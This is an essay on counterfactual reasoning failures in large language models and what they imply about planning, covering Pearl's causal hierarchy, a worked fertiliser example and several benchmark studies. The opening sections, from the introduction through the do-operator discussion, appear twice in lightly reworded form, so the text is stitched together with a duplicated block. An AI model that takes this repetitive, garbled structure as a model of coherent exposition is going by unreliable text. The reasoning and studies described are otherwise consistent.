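# Counterfactual reasoning failures in language models and what they show about planning

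## What a counterfactual question asks for, and why planning needs it

A counterfactual question asks what would follow, or would have followed, if something untrue were true. One example is "If I had caught the earlier train, would I have made the meeting?" People work through such questions when they assign blame, explain an accident or decide what to do differently next time. Large language models often get them wrong. They answer from the usual facts, apply the usual rule, or start from the supposition and stop applying it partway through.

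Planning, like answering a counterfactual question, involves working out the results of things that have not happened and mostly never will. Language models' wrong answers to counterfactual questions may therefore be evidence that they cannot really plan, but how strong that evidence is depends on what the questions require. The word "counterfactual" covers questions with several rather different requirements, and researchers have not always distinguished them.

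### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, which consists of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training adjusts these weights. In pre-training, the first stage, developers run an enormous amount of text through the network. At each point in a text, the network assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next, given the tokens before it. If the token that actually came next had a low probability, the training procedure adjusts the weights to raise it. This process, called next-token prediction, produces a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions.

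Models acquire this habit in post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred experts, describes the usual methods. Developers may train the base model further on chosen examples, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can come from human judgements of which answer is better, or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct or a piece of code runs.

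Reinforcement learning also produces reasoning models, which write out long working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The same assessment includes two responses to a riddle about something "dark as night in the morning light" that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without this training answered "sugar cube" and then explained why the clues fitted. A reasoning model tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues, found two of those answers forced, and settled on coffee.

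A language model can draw on two sources of information when it answers a question. One is parametric knowledge, which is stored in weights that normally stay fixed after training, and the other is the prompt. The two usually agree or cover different matters, but they conflict when the prompt supposes something that contradicts a stored fact. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) point out in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* that following the prompt is not enough in such cases. Asked where the Eiffel Tower would stand if Paris were in Italy, a model has to let the premise replace the stored fact that Paris is in France (contextual override) and still use the stored fact that the tower is in Paris (selective retrieval).

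### Premises and what they leave in place

Any supposition that someone adopts for the sake of reasoning is a hypothetical premise. It may be true, false or undecided: "suppose it rains tomorrow" is one. A counterfactual premise is narrower. It contradicts what is true, or what the model has learned. The second half of that definition matters for language models, because what they have learned can be out of date. A correct report of last week's election works as a counterfactual premise for a model whose training data stop a year earlier. (Usage varies here. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, use "hypothetical" for questions about future actions only.)

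Understanding a counterfactual premise means keeping track of two situations. *Imaginative Thought*, a review of psychological work, gives the example "If Abi had pressed the button the machine would have stopped". A listener pictures Abi pressing the button and the machine stopping, but also the presumed facts, in which she did not press it and the machine kept running. The evidence for this is indirect. When people are then told that the machine did not stop, they conclude that Abi did not press the button more often if they were given the counterfactual than if they were given the plain conditional "If Abi pressed the button the machine stopped". According to the review, the plain conditional brings only the first situation to mind.

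A reasoner who keeps the facts in mind must still decide which of them to change. Most people accept the sentence "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have", even though both make the same supposition. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, traces the difference to what the reasoner holds fixed. In the first sentence, Kennedy's death stays fixed as a known fact, so somebody must have killed him. The second requires going back to before the shooting and replaying history without Oswald's shot, so Kennedy's death is no longer a given.

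Philosophers have tried to settle what else should change by asking which imagined world most resembles the actual one, an approach that goes back to David Lewis. Kit Fine raised a well-known objection. "Had Nixon pressed the button, a nuclear war would have started" seems true, yet a world where Nixon presses a disconnected button is far more like ours than one where a nuclear war starts. Pearl replies that the reasoner should change only what is needed to get the button pressed, which does not include disconnecting it. Anyone who marks a model's answer to a counterfactual question as wrong relies on some such rule, explicitly or not.

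### Three tasks that share a name

Papers on language models use "counterfactual" for at least three tasks.

Some counterfactual questions are about what would follow from a false premise, such as Paris being in Italy. They are difficult because the premise contradicts information the model has stored.

Others, called counterfactual variants, take a familiar task and change one of its default rules, as in addition in base 9. The variant differs from the version of the task that is most common in the training data, but it doesn't have to assume anything false about the world, since base 9 arithmetic is valid.

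The remaining use, the one closest to everyday speech, concerns what would have happened in a particular past case if one thing had been different. Khamseh gives an example in *Lecture 15*, part of an Edinburgh course on causal inference. You go to a bar in Cowgate on a Friday night, wait forty minutes for a drink, and say that you should have gone to Teviot. But the wait is evidence about the evening. Perhaps all the students are out, in which case Teviot would have been slow too. A good answer has to use what happened in Cowgate to work out what would have happened at Teviot.

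### Pearl's three levels and three steps

Judea Pearl's theory of causation distinguishes these tasks precisely by sorting causal questions into three levels, often pictured as rungs of a ladder.

The lowest level, association, concerns what seeing one thing tells you about another. It is written P(y | x), the probability of y given that we observe x. The next level, intervention, concerns the effect of doing something. It is written P(y | do(x)), where do(x) means that somebody sets x to a value from outside, so the value carries no evidence about whatever usually causes x. The top level, the counterfactual, concerns a case already observed, in which x′ happened and y′ followed. The question is how probable y would have been under x instead, written P(yₓ | x′, y′). *3 layer causal hierarchy* illustrates the upper two levels with aspirin. "If I take aspirin, will my headache go?" is a question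 about an intervention, and "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" is a counterfactual question.

A small example makes the levels come apart. Suppose that the harvest from a field, y, depends on the sacks of fertiliser spread on it, x, according to

y = 2x + u

where u stands for everything else that affects the field that year, such as soil and weather. Nobody measures u, but over all fields it averages 0. One particular field received 3 sacks and yielded 7 tonnes. What would it have yielded with 5?

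Pearl's procedure has three steps.

1. *Abduction.* Infer the hidden circumstances from what was observed. Since 7 = 2 × 3 + u, this field had u = 1.
2. *Action.* Set x to 5, and drop whatever explained its actual value. It no longer matters why the farmer chose 3.
3. *Prediction.* Work out y with the new x and the inferred u: 2 × 5 + 1 = 11.

If we spread 5 sacks on a randomly chosen field, we know nothing about its u, so our best guess is the average, 0, and the predicted harvest is 10 tonnes. This answers the intervention question. The answer to the association question also depends on which farmers use 5 sacks. Suppose farmers with good soil tend to buy more fertiliser, so that u averages 2 among fields whose farmers used 5 sacks. Then someone who learns only that a field received 5 sacks should expect 12 tonnes.

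| Question | Level | Value of u | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A field turns out to have had 5 sacks. What did it probably yield? | Association | 2, the average for such fields | 12 |
| We spread 5 sacks on a field chosen at random. What will it yield? | Intervention | 0, the average for all fields | 10 |
| This field had 3 sacks and yielded 7. What would 5 have given? | Counterfactual | 1, inferred from this field | 11 |

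Every row uses the same equation and the same number of sacks, and only the treatment of u differs. A system that answers 10 to the last question has done the arithmetic correctly but has answered for fields in general rather than for this field.

In general, a model consists of background variables U, other variables V, and a set of functions that determine each variable in V from the rest. The counterfactual Yₓ(u) is the value Y would have had in circumstances u if X had been x. Pearl defines it as the solution for Y when the equation for X is replaced by the constant x. Often the evidence does not determine u as precisely as it does in the field. Abduction then means updating a probability distribution over u from P(u) to P(u | e), where e is the evidence. Several values of u may remain possible, so the counterfactual question may have several defensible answers.

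The do-operator cannot express all this by itself. Khamseh shows that writing the bar example with it alone produces a clash, because the expression becomes the expected serving time given that we go to Teviot and that the serving time was forty minutes. The example involves two serving times, one for each bar, and they need separate symbols. *World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that predict the results of actions, explains that answering a counterfactual question by simulation requires the actual and imagined runs to share the same inferred hidden state and differ only in the action.

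Equations like the one above allow a shortcut. In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025) study the form y = βx + u, where the counterfactual value is the observed y plus β times the change in x. For the field, that is 7 + 2 × 2 = 11, the same answer as before. This calculation doesn't need a separate step to infer u, because the observed 7 already includes it.

Vashishtha and colleagues argue that many papers that claim to test counterfactual reasoning test intervention instead, because they leave no hidden value to infer. If the prompt states that u is 1 and asks for y when x is 5, the model can reach 11 without abduction. They say the same of base-9 addition, which amounts to do(base = 9) and has no unknown to recover. I think this also holds for most false-premise questions, although there the model must recall the other facts instead of reading them in the prompt.

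## What a counterfactual question asks for, and why planning needs it

A counterfactual question is about what would follow, or would have followed, from something that is not true. One example is "If I had caught the earlier train, would I have made the meeting?" People use such questions when they assign blame, explain an accident or decide what to do differently next time. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, often get them wrong. They answer from the usual facts, apply the usual rule, or start from the supposition and stop following it partway through.

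Planning also involves working out the results of things that have not happened and mostly never will. Wrong answers to counterfactual questions could therefore be evidence that language models cannot really plan, but the strength of that evidence depends on what the questions require. The word "counterfactual" covers questions with several different requirements, which researchers have not always distinguished.

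### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Training adjusts these strengths, which are numbers called weights. In the first stage, pre-training, developers run a huge amount of text through the network. At each point in a text, the network assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next, given the tokens before it. If the token that actually came next had a low probability, the training procedure adjusts the weights to raise it. This process, called next-token prediction, produces a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but doesn't reliably answer questions.

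The model acquires the habit during post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual methods. Developers may train the base model further on chosen examples, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can come from human judgements of which answer is better, or from an automatic check, such as comparing a sum with its known result or testing whether a piece of code runs.

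Reinforcement learning also produces reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with two responses to a riddle about something "dark as night in the morning light" that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without this training answered "sugar cube" and then explained why the clues fitted. A reasoning system tested a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues, found that two of them fit poorly, and settled on coffee.

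A language model can draw its answers from the prompt and from parametric knowledge, which is stored in its weights and normally fixed after training. The two usually agree or cover different matters, but a supposition that contradicts a stored fact puts them in conflict. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) points out that following the prompt is not enough in such cases. To say where the Eiffel Tower would be if Paris were in Italy, a model has to let the premise replace the stored fact that Paris is in France (contextual override) and still use the stored fact that the tower is in Paris (selective retrieval).

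### Premises and what they leave in place

Any supposition that someone adopts for the sake of reasoning is a hypothetical premise. It may be true, false or undecided: "suppose it rains tomorrow" is one. A counterfactual premise is narrower. It contradicts what is true, or what the model has learned. The second half of that definition matters for language models, because what they have learned can be out of date. A correct report of last week's election works as a counterfactual premise for a model whose training data stop a year earlier. (Usage varies here. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, use "hypothetical" only for questions about changes that lie in the future.)

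Understanding a counterfactual premise means keeping track of two situations. *Imaginative Thought*, a work on the psychology of imagination, gives the example "If Abi had pressed the button the machine would have stopped". A listener pictures Abi pressing the button and the machine stopping, but also the presumed facts, in which Abi did not press it and the machine kept running. The evidence for this is indirect. When people are then told that the machine did not stop, they are far more likely to conclude that Abi did not press the button after hearing the counterfactual than after hearing the plain conditional "If Abi pressed the button the machine stopped". The proposed explanation is that the plain conditional brings to mind only the situation in which Abi pressed the button and the machine stopped.

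A reasoner who keeps the facts in mind must still decide which of them to change. Most people accept the sentence "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have", even though the supposition is the same in both. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, traces the difference to what the reasoner holds fixed. In the first sentence, Kennedy's death stays fixed as a known fact, so somebody must have killed him. For the second, the reasoner goes back to before the shooting and imagines events unfolding again without Oswald's shot, so Kennedy may not die.

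Philosophers have tried to settle what else should change by asking which imagined world most resembles the actual one, an approach associated with David Lewis. Kit Fine raised a well-known objection. "Had Nixon pressed the button, a nuclear war would have started" seems true, yet a world in which Nixon presses the button and someone has disconnected the switch looks far more like ours than a world in ruins does. Pearl replies that the reasoner should change only what is needed to get the button pressed, which doesn't include disconnecting the switch. Anyone who marks a model's answer to a counterfactual question as wrong relies on some such rule, whether or not the test states it.

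### Three tasks that share a name

Papers on language models use "counterfactual" for at least three tasks.

Some counterfactual questions give the model a false premise, such as Paris being in Italy, and require it to work out what would follow. They are difficult because the premise conflicts with what the model has stored.

Others, called counterfactual variants, change one default rule of a familiar task, such as doing addition in base 9 instead of base 10. They depart from the version of the task that is most common in the training data. They need not assume anything false about the world, since base 9 arithmetic is valid.

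In the remaining use, which is the closest to everyday speech, we ask what would have happened in a particular case if one thing had been different. Khamseh gives an example in *Lecture 15*, part of an Edinburgh course on causal inference. You go to a bar in Cowgate on a Friday night, wait forty minutes for a drink, and say that you should have gone to Teviot. But the wait is evidence about the evening. Perhaps all the students are out, in which case Teviot would have been slow as well. A good answer has to use what happened in Cowgate to work out what would have happened at Teviot.

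### Pearl's three levels and three steps

We can use Pearl's theory of causation to say exactly how these tasks differ. His note *3 layer causal hierarchy* sorts causal questions into three levels, which people often picture as rungs of a ladder.

The lowest level, association, concerns what seeing one thing tells you about another. It is written P(y | x), the probability of y given that we observe x. The next level, intervention, concerns what happens when someone acts. It is written P(y | do(x)), where do(x) means that someone sets x to a value from outside, so that the value carries no evidence about whatever usually causes x. At the top level, the counterfactual, we have already observed that x′ happened and y′ followed, and we ask how probable y would have been under x instead, written P(yₓ | x′, y′). For example, "If I take aspirin, will my headache go?" is a question about an intervention,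 while "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" is counterfactual.

A small example makes the levels come apart. Suppose that the harvest from a field, y, depends on the sacks of fertiliser spread on it, x, according to

y = 2x + u

where u stands for everything else that affects the field that year, such as soil and weather. Nobody measures u, but over all fields it averages 0. One particular field received 3 sacks and yielded 7 tonnes. What would it have yielded with 5?

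Pearl's procedure has three steps.

1. *Abduction.* Infer the hidden circumstances from the observation. Since 7 = 2 × 3 + u, this field had u = 1.
2. *Action.* Set x to 5, and drop whatever explained its actual value. It no longer matters why the farmer chose 3.
3. *Prediction.* Work out y with the new x and the inferred u: 2 × 5 + 1 = 11.

If we spread 5 sacks on a randomly chosen field, we know nothing about its u, so our best guess for u is the average, 0, and we predict a harvest of 10 tonnes. This answers the intervention question. The association question needs one more fact. Suppose farmers with good soil tend to buy more fertiliser, so that u averages 2 among fields that in fact received 5 sacks. Someone who learns only that a field received 5 sacks should then expect 12 tonnes.

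| Question | Level | Value of u | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A field turns out to have had 5 sacks. What did it probably yield? | Association | 2, the average for such fields | 12 |
| We spread 5 sacks on a field chosen at random. What will it yield? | Intervention | 0, the average for all fields | 10 |
| This field had 3 sacks and yielded 7. What would 5 have given? | Counterfactual | 1, inferred from this field | 11 |

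Every row uses the same equation and the same number of sacks, and only the treatment of u differs. If a system answers 10 to the last question, its arithmetic is correct, but it has given the answer for fields in general instead of for this field.

In the general theory, a model consists of background variables U, other variables V, and a set of functions that determine each variable in V from the rest. The counterfactual Yₓ(u) is the value Y would have had if X had been x in circumstances u. Pearl defines it as the solution for Y after replacing the function for X with the constant x. Often the evidence e does not determine u exactly. Abduction then means updating a probability distribution over u from P(u) to P(u | e). If several values of u remain possible, the question may have several defensible answers.

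The do-operator alone cannot express all this. Khamseh shows why with the bar example. Written with the do-operator, the question becomes the expected serving time, given that we go to Teviot and that the serving time was forty minutes. This expression uses the same symbol for the serving times at two different bars, which need separate symbols. *World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that predict the results of actions, makes a similar point about simulation. To answer a counterfactual question, the actual run and the imagined run must share the same inferred hidden state and differ only in the action.

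Vashishtha and colleagues argue that many papers which seem to test counterfactual reasoning test intervention instead, because they leave nothing hidden. A model that is told u is 1 and asked for y when x is 5 can reach 11 without any abduction. They make the same complaint about base-9 addition, which amounts to do(base = 9) with no unknown to recover. Most false-premise questions also test intervention, though the model must recall the remaining facts from memory. The dispute is partly about the word "counterfactual", and Vashishtha and colleagues grant that many of the papers they list were about robustness or bias and never used the term in its causal sense. Even so, a model's score on one of these tasks does not measure its performance on the others.

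### Planning and the actions nobody takes

Planning is choosing among actions by working out where they would lead. Pearl gives the standard formula for a rational choice. For each option x, take every possible outcome y, multiply its utility by the probability that it would come about if one did x, and add up the results:

EU(x) = Σ P(Yₓ = y) × utility(y)

The agent then picks the option with the highest total. To use the formula, it needs a value of P(Yₓ = y) for every option, including the ones it goes on to reject. A driver comparing four routes has to estimate how long each would take, but drives only one of them. When an agent chooses one of n options, n − 1 of the suppositions end up false.

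When the driver chooses, none of these premises is false yet. They are hypothetical, and all but one become counterfactual when the driver sets off. But longer plans bring in premises that contradict the facts at the time of planning. Suppose a red block sits on a blue one and the goal is to have blue on red. The first move puts the red block on the table. To find the next move, the planner must reason as if nothing sat on the blue block, although the red block is still there. It must set aside that one fact and keep the others. This looks much like contextual override and selective retrieval, with the present state of the blocks in place of stored knowledge.

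A world model is an internal representation of a situation and its rules that lets one work out what follows from a change. *Counterfactuals in Minds and Machines* (Tsirtsis, Gerstenberg and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) quotes the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who wrote in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions could "try out various alternatives" before anything happened. The tutorial also shows how such a model could answer questions about the past. Suppose ball A strikes ball B, and B rolls through a gate. On the tutorial's account, a viewer judges whether A caused this by mentally rerunning the scene without A. If B would have missed the gate, A made the difference. A model that can do this would also help a player decide whether to take ball A off the table before the next shot.

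Judgements about the past can inform plans more directly. Tsirtsis and colleagues describe a study of reports in which professional pilots wrote about how near misses could have gone better, and then what they intended to do in future. For example, a pilot says he would not have begun the landing attempt if he had understood the controller, and resolves to repeat every instruction back from now on. The farmer is in a similar position the following spring. The amount of fertiliser needed to get 11 tonnes from the same field depends on where last year's extra tonne came from. If it came from good soil, u is still 1 and 5 sacks are enough. If it came from a wet summer, u averages 0 again and the farmer needs 5½ sacks.

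Planning calls for abduction when hidden circumstances carry over from the past into the future, but a great deal of planning does not need it. In chess, for example, the whole position is visible, so there is no u to recover. Dechter's (2023) *Lecture 6*, which presents Pearl's ladder to students, accordingly puts tool users on the middle rung, intervention, "if they act by planning and not merely by imitation".

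### The argument from wrong answers to no planning

Spelled out, the tempting argument runs as follows.

1. Language models reason poorly from counterfactual premises.
2. They do so because they lack a world model.
3. Planning requires a world model.
4. Therefore language models do not really plan.

Grimaldi (2026) argues in *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* that the failures of text-only language models are consistent with their lacking a structured causal model, which could hold an individual case fixed while changing one thing about it. Grimaldi doesn't claim that this lack causes the failures, because no single failure settles the matter. As a better test, Grimaldi suggests rewording the same case in many ways and checking whether the answer stays the same.

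The argument is valid, so any fault must be in its premises. The premise about poor reasoning holds only if current models still show these failures and the failures are all of one ability. Bad results on base-9 sums, on Paris in Italy and on the field with 3 sacks might have three separate causes.

Poor answers are evidence of a missing world model only if other explanations can be excluded. A model could represent the changed situation and still give the stock answer because training strongly favoured it. It could also reason correctly but make an arithmetic error. The design of the networks doesn't seem to rule out counterfactual reasoning either. In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on sequences generated by equations of the form y = βx + u. Given enough examples in the prompt, the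 standard version came close to the best achievable error on counterfactual questions. But these networks were trained on exactly this task, so the result leaves open what next-token prediction on ordinary text teaches.

The premise that connects world models with planning is plausible, but the argument also needs the failed tests to measure what planning requires. Pearl calls P(Yₓ = y), the quantity in the formula for choice, a "prospective" counterfactual, and planning does need counterfactuals in that sense. But on the ladder this quantity is an intervention. Retrospective questions, which require abduction from an observed case, sit one level higher. A system that can answer questions at the top level can also answer those below it, but the reverse does not hold. A system might therefore fail every question like the one about the field and still predict the results of its own moves well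 enough to choose among them. Failures on plain interventions would be stronger evidence against the claim that models plan, especially if they occurred in the same domain as the planning, since a system could have a serviceable model of chess and none of farming.

Finally, the word "really" is ambiguous. It could mean that language models never choose by working out consequences, that they do so unreliably, or that they do so only when they can write the steps out. Evidence for the third claim may not support the first.

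## Premises that contradict what the model has learned

To answer where the Eiffel Tower would be if Paris were in Italy, a model has to identify the tower's city and then that city's country. It needs selective retrieval to get Paris from memory and contextual override to replace France with Italy, even though the two stored facts usually appear together.

A model can make two opposite errors here. If it answers "France", it has ignored the premise, an error Yamin and colleagues call context-ignoring. They also ask where the Eiffel Tower would stand if New York were in Canada. A model that answers "Canada" has applied the premise to a fact it doesn't affect, which they call context-overfitting.

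The Paris question can detect only context-ignoring, because the right answer, Italy, appears in the question. A model that repeated the country it had just read would get full marks. The answer key also relies on a convention, Pearl's advice to change only what the premise requires. Without that convention, someone might object that an Italian Paris would never have held the French exhibition of 1889, for which Eiffel's company built the tower, so the tower might not exist. Both problems recur in research on false premises, where models can reach right answers by a shortcut and a careful person could defend some answers marked wrong.

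### Vegetarian cats

*Counterfactual reasoning: Testing language models' understanding of hypothetical scenarios* (Li, Yu and Ettinger, 2023) was an early study that dealt with the shortcuts. It tested GPT-2, GPT-3, and three networks that fill in missing words (BERT, RoBERTa and MPNet), all now mainly of historical interest. The researchers gave each model the start of a short text and compared the probabilities it assigned to two possible endings. One text began "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them" and went on to what families would feed their cats, with "cabbages" and "fish" as the endings. The study used 128 items from earlier experiments on human readers and 10,720 that the researchers generated.

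On the generated items, GPT-3 favoured the "cabbages" type of ending 71.3% of the time after the counterfactual premise and 2.5% of the time after a true one ("Because cats are carnivores"). This difference is consistent with contextual override, but also with word association, since vegetarians and cabbages often appear together in ordinary text. A network that raised the probability of "cabbages" whenever it had just read "vegetarians" would produce the same result without understanding what "if" means.

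Li, Yu and Ettinger therefore kept the premise and began the next sentence with "In reality". A model that understands the text should now switch its ending to "fish", even though the premise still contains the word "vegetarians".

| Model | "Cabbages" favoured after the premise (should be high) | "Cabbages" favoured after the premise and "In reality" (should be low) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 53.7% | 51.9% |
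| BERT | 34.2% | 39.4% |
| RoBERTa | 61.4% | 57.3% |
| MPNet | 66.9% | 58.1% |
| GPT-3 | 71.3% | 28.0% |

Only GPT-3 switched, and on the smaller hand-written set its figure fell much less, from 68.8% to 56.2%.

In a further control, the researchers replaced "cats" with "pets", so that GPT-3 could not rely on stored facts about what the animals eat. Only the grammar then indicated the right answer. "If the pets were vegetarians" implies that they are not, so the sentence about what people actually feed them should end with "fish", whereas after "Because the pets are vegetarians" it should end with "cabbages". On the generated items, GPT-3 favoured "fish" 47.6% of the time after "if" and 32.2% after "because", so the grammar had some effect. But with no opening sentence, the figure was 73.8%. Mentioning vegetarians made GPT-3 favour "cabbages" more often, even when the sentence implied that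 the pets eat other things.

The more strongly a model favoured "fish" without a premise, the more strongly it tended to favour "cabbages" with one. This was unexpected, because a well-learned fact should have been harder to override if stored facts and premises simply competed. Li, Yu and Ettinger suggest that facts which come up often in training also come up often in counterfactual sentences, so the model has had more training in overriding them.

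### Rain that spreads deserts

Yamin and colleagues asked much stronger models yes-or-no questions about causes, on which guessing would score 50%. Each prompt asked the model to assume that one event causes another, and then asked whether a given event "logically" causes a further one. They tested GPT-4o in three ways: with a direct question, with an instruction to think step by step, and after fine-tuning on 160 counterfactual examples with worked explanations. They also tested GPT-5 in its reasoning mode.

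| The premise | Example of a premise | Question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with stored knowledge | Excessive rain causes flooding | Does excessive rain cause damage to infrastructure? | 90 to 100% |
| Adds something new | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables | Does excessive rain improve Timmy's health? | 60 to 75%, or about 90% after fine-tuning |
| Contradicts stored knowledge | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand | Does excessive rain promote cactus growth? | Near 50%, and only slightly higher after fine-tuning |
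| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks | Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | High, and nearly perfect for GPT-5 |

The models could evidently chain two causes together and ignore an irrelevant premise, but their accuracy fell sharply when the premise contradicted what they had learned. GPT-5's long reasoning did not prevent this drop.

How much this proves depends on whether the answer key is right. The expected answer about cacti is yes, because under the premise rain spreads deserts, and cacti grow in deserts. But too much water rots a cactus, and the premise doesn't change that. Selective retrieval means keeping every fact the premise leaves untouched, so a reader who does this has a good case for answering no. The step from more desert to more cacti is shaky even without the false premise, since many deserts have no cacti.

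The cactus example is probably not an isolated case, given how the researchers made the questions. They had a language model write the contradictory premises by asking it for effects opposite to the real ones, such as cancer leading to a longer life. Someone told to assume that cancer lengthens life must decide how much other medical knowledge to set aside, and the prompt includes no guidance on this. It says "Assume that" and then, in the direct version, "Feel free to extrapolate beyond the given context", which could encourage a model to use the very facts it must ignore to match the answer key.

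A score near 50% is also hard to interpret. A model could get it by ignoring every premise, by wavering between the premise and the stored fact, or by reasoning carefully to conclusions that differ from the answer key about half the time. Yamin and colleagues report wavering. They give no human scores on the same questions, which would have shown how far the key matches ordinary judgement. Fine-tuning on 160 examples brought GPT-4o to about 90% on premises that added something new, so some of its earlier errors there may have come from uncertainty about what the questioner wanted. The same examples barely helped with contradictory premises, perhaps because stored facts are hard to override or because those questions follow no consistent rule that a model could learn.

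### Small networks in an invented world

Commercial models go through post-training that rewards factual accuracy, which might make them keep relying on stored facts when a premise contradicts them. To remove that influence, Yamin and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on an invented world of entities joined at random by relations, with one token for each entity and each relation. The networks memorised all the single links and were also trained on some of the facts that follow from two links in a row. Training continued until they could infer two-link facts that were not in the training data.

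The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on equal numbers of three types of counterfactual questions. Some premises changed the first link, as in "If Paris was in Spain, what language would be spoken in Paris?" Others changed the last link, as in the question about the Eiffel Tower and Italy. The rest were irrelevant, such as New York being in Canada.

During fine-tuning, the networks soon learned to repeat the entity named in the premise. This shortcut always gives the correct answer when the premise changes the last link. The networks never did well on irrelevant premises, although these made up a third of the examples.

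Fine-tuning often damages what a network learned earlier, so the researchers checked whether any new task would have caused the same trouble. They fine-tuned a network to write out the intermediate steps of ordinary factual questions, and it reached 100% accuracy, which suggested that the difficulty came from the counterfactual task. But when they mixed counterfactual examples into the original training instead of adding them afterwards, accuracy approached 100% even on the worst of the three types. Networks learned faster if a special token marked the counterfactual examples, but they succeeded without it.

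Transformers can therefore learn override and selective retrieval together, at least for chains of two links in a tiny world. This is evidence that the architecture isn't to blame for the failures. It is weaker evidence about GPT-5, because the small networks mostly erred by following the prompt too readily, whereas the commercial models had trouble with premises that contradicted stored facts.

### Logic with unbelievable conclusions

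Formal logic offers cleaner questions, because the premises alone determine whether a conclusion follows. Suppose that if all cars are vehicles, then all aircraft are planes, and that some aircraft are not planes. It follows that some cars are not vehicles. Swapping "cars" and "vehicles" keeps the argument's form but changes the conclusion to the true statement that some vehicles are not cars. Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, gave both versions to a small DeepSeek reasoning model several times. It accepted only the conclusion that is true in real life.

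They ran such comparisons on 11 models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, three Llama models, two Qwen 2.5 models, DeepSeek-V3, and a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. They prompted the models to judge validity and disregard whether the premises were true. Across six sets of problems, the models averaged 72% accuracy on valid arguments whose conclusions agreed with common knowledge and 58% on those whose conclusions contradicted it.

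The gap averages 14 points but varies widely across datasets and models. On one set of syllogisms (arguments with two premises about "all", "some" or "no" members of a class), it was 27 points. Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 87.9% to 28.0% on the conflicting cases in that set, while o3-mini scored 89.7% on both kinds. On CounterLogic, the benchmark the researchers built for the purpose, the gap averages only about 4 points, and some models do slightly better on conflicting cases. The other four sets had no believability labels, so the researchers used the models' own judgements of which conclusions were true, and in one of these sets conflicting cases outnumbered the others by about 15 to 1. The syllogisms are the most convincing evidence, and the two reasoning models had almost no gap on them, but o3-mini still lost about 15 points on two of the less controlled sets.

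Negation widened the gap, but longer chains of deduction did not. The gap was minimal for simple "if p then q" arguments and reached 32 points for arguments of the form "p or q; not p; therefore q".

Joishy and colleagues then tried a remedy called Flag & Reason. They first asked the model a yes-or-no question about whether the conclusion was factually correct. In the next message of the same conversation, they asked whether it followed from the premises. The average gap halved to 7 points, and overall accuracy rose by 4 points. On the syllogisms, GPT-4o rose from 86.8% to 99.7%, but Llama 3.1 8B fell from 95.5% to 84.1%. Putting both questions in a single message gave no benefit.

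The extra question contains no information about the logic of the argument. If answering it raises GPT-4o's scores to nearly perfect, GPT-4o could already carry out the inference, and something else caused its earlier errors. Joishy and colleagues call this a failure to inhibit belief. A more modest description is that the models were confusing whether a conclusion is true with whether it follows from the premises, and did better once they had answered the two questions separately.

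Other work suggests that a model can go along with a false statement while internally representing it as false. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put invented facts in prompts for Qwen3-8B. When the unmodified model used such a fact, it almost always named the prompt as the source. They also translated the model's internal activity into words, and found that words such as "false" and "wrong" came up more often than when the prompt contained no invented fact. For this measurement, the model processed text written by a fine-tuned version of itself, but the results were similar when it only read the prompt. According to the psychological account of counterfactuals, people need to do something like this, keeping both the supposition and the facts in mind. Doing so doesn't guarantee that the model will reason well from the supposition.

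### Wikipedia with the names changed

If stored facts leak into a model's answers, its mistakes should often be the stored facts themselves. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemoReason*. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on well-known subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of every text by replacing the people, places, organisations, dates and numbers. Rules kept each version coherent, so that events stayed in order and casualties still added up to their total. Each question still required the same reasoning.

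They tested nine models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, two Qwen3.5 models, Gemma 4, Llama 3.1 8B and two versions of OLMo 3. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacements, every model scored 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points lower on the fictitious texts. The drop across all questions was smaller. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the nine, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, so its error rate nearly doubled.

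When a model got a reasoning question about a fictitious text wrong, it gave the answer from the original article only 1.0 to 3.2% of the time. The invented names might have kept the models from recalling the original facts, so the researchers restored the real names for four of the models and changed only the numbers and dates. The rate stayed between about 2 and 3%. Repeating a memorized answer, the most obvious way to ignore the context, therefore accounts for very few of the errors in this test.

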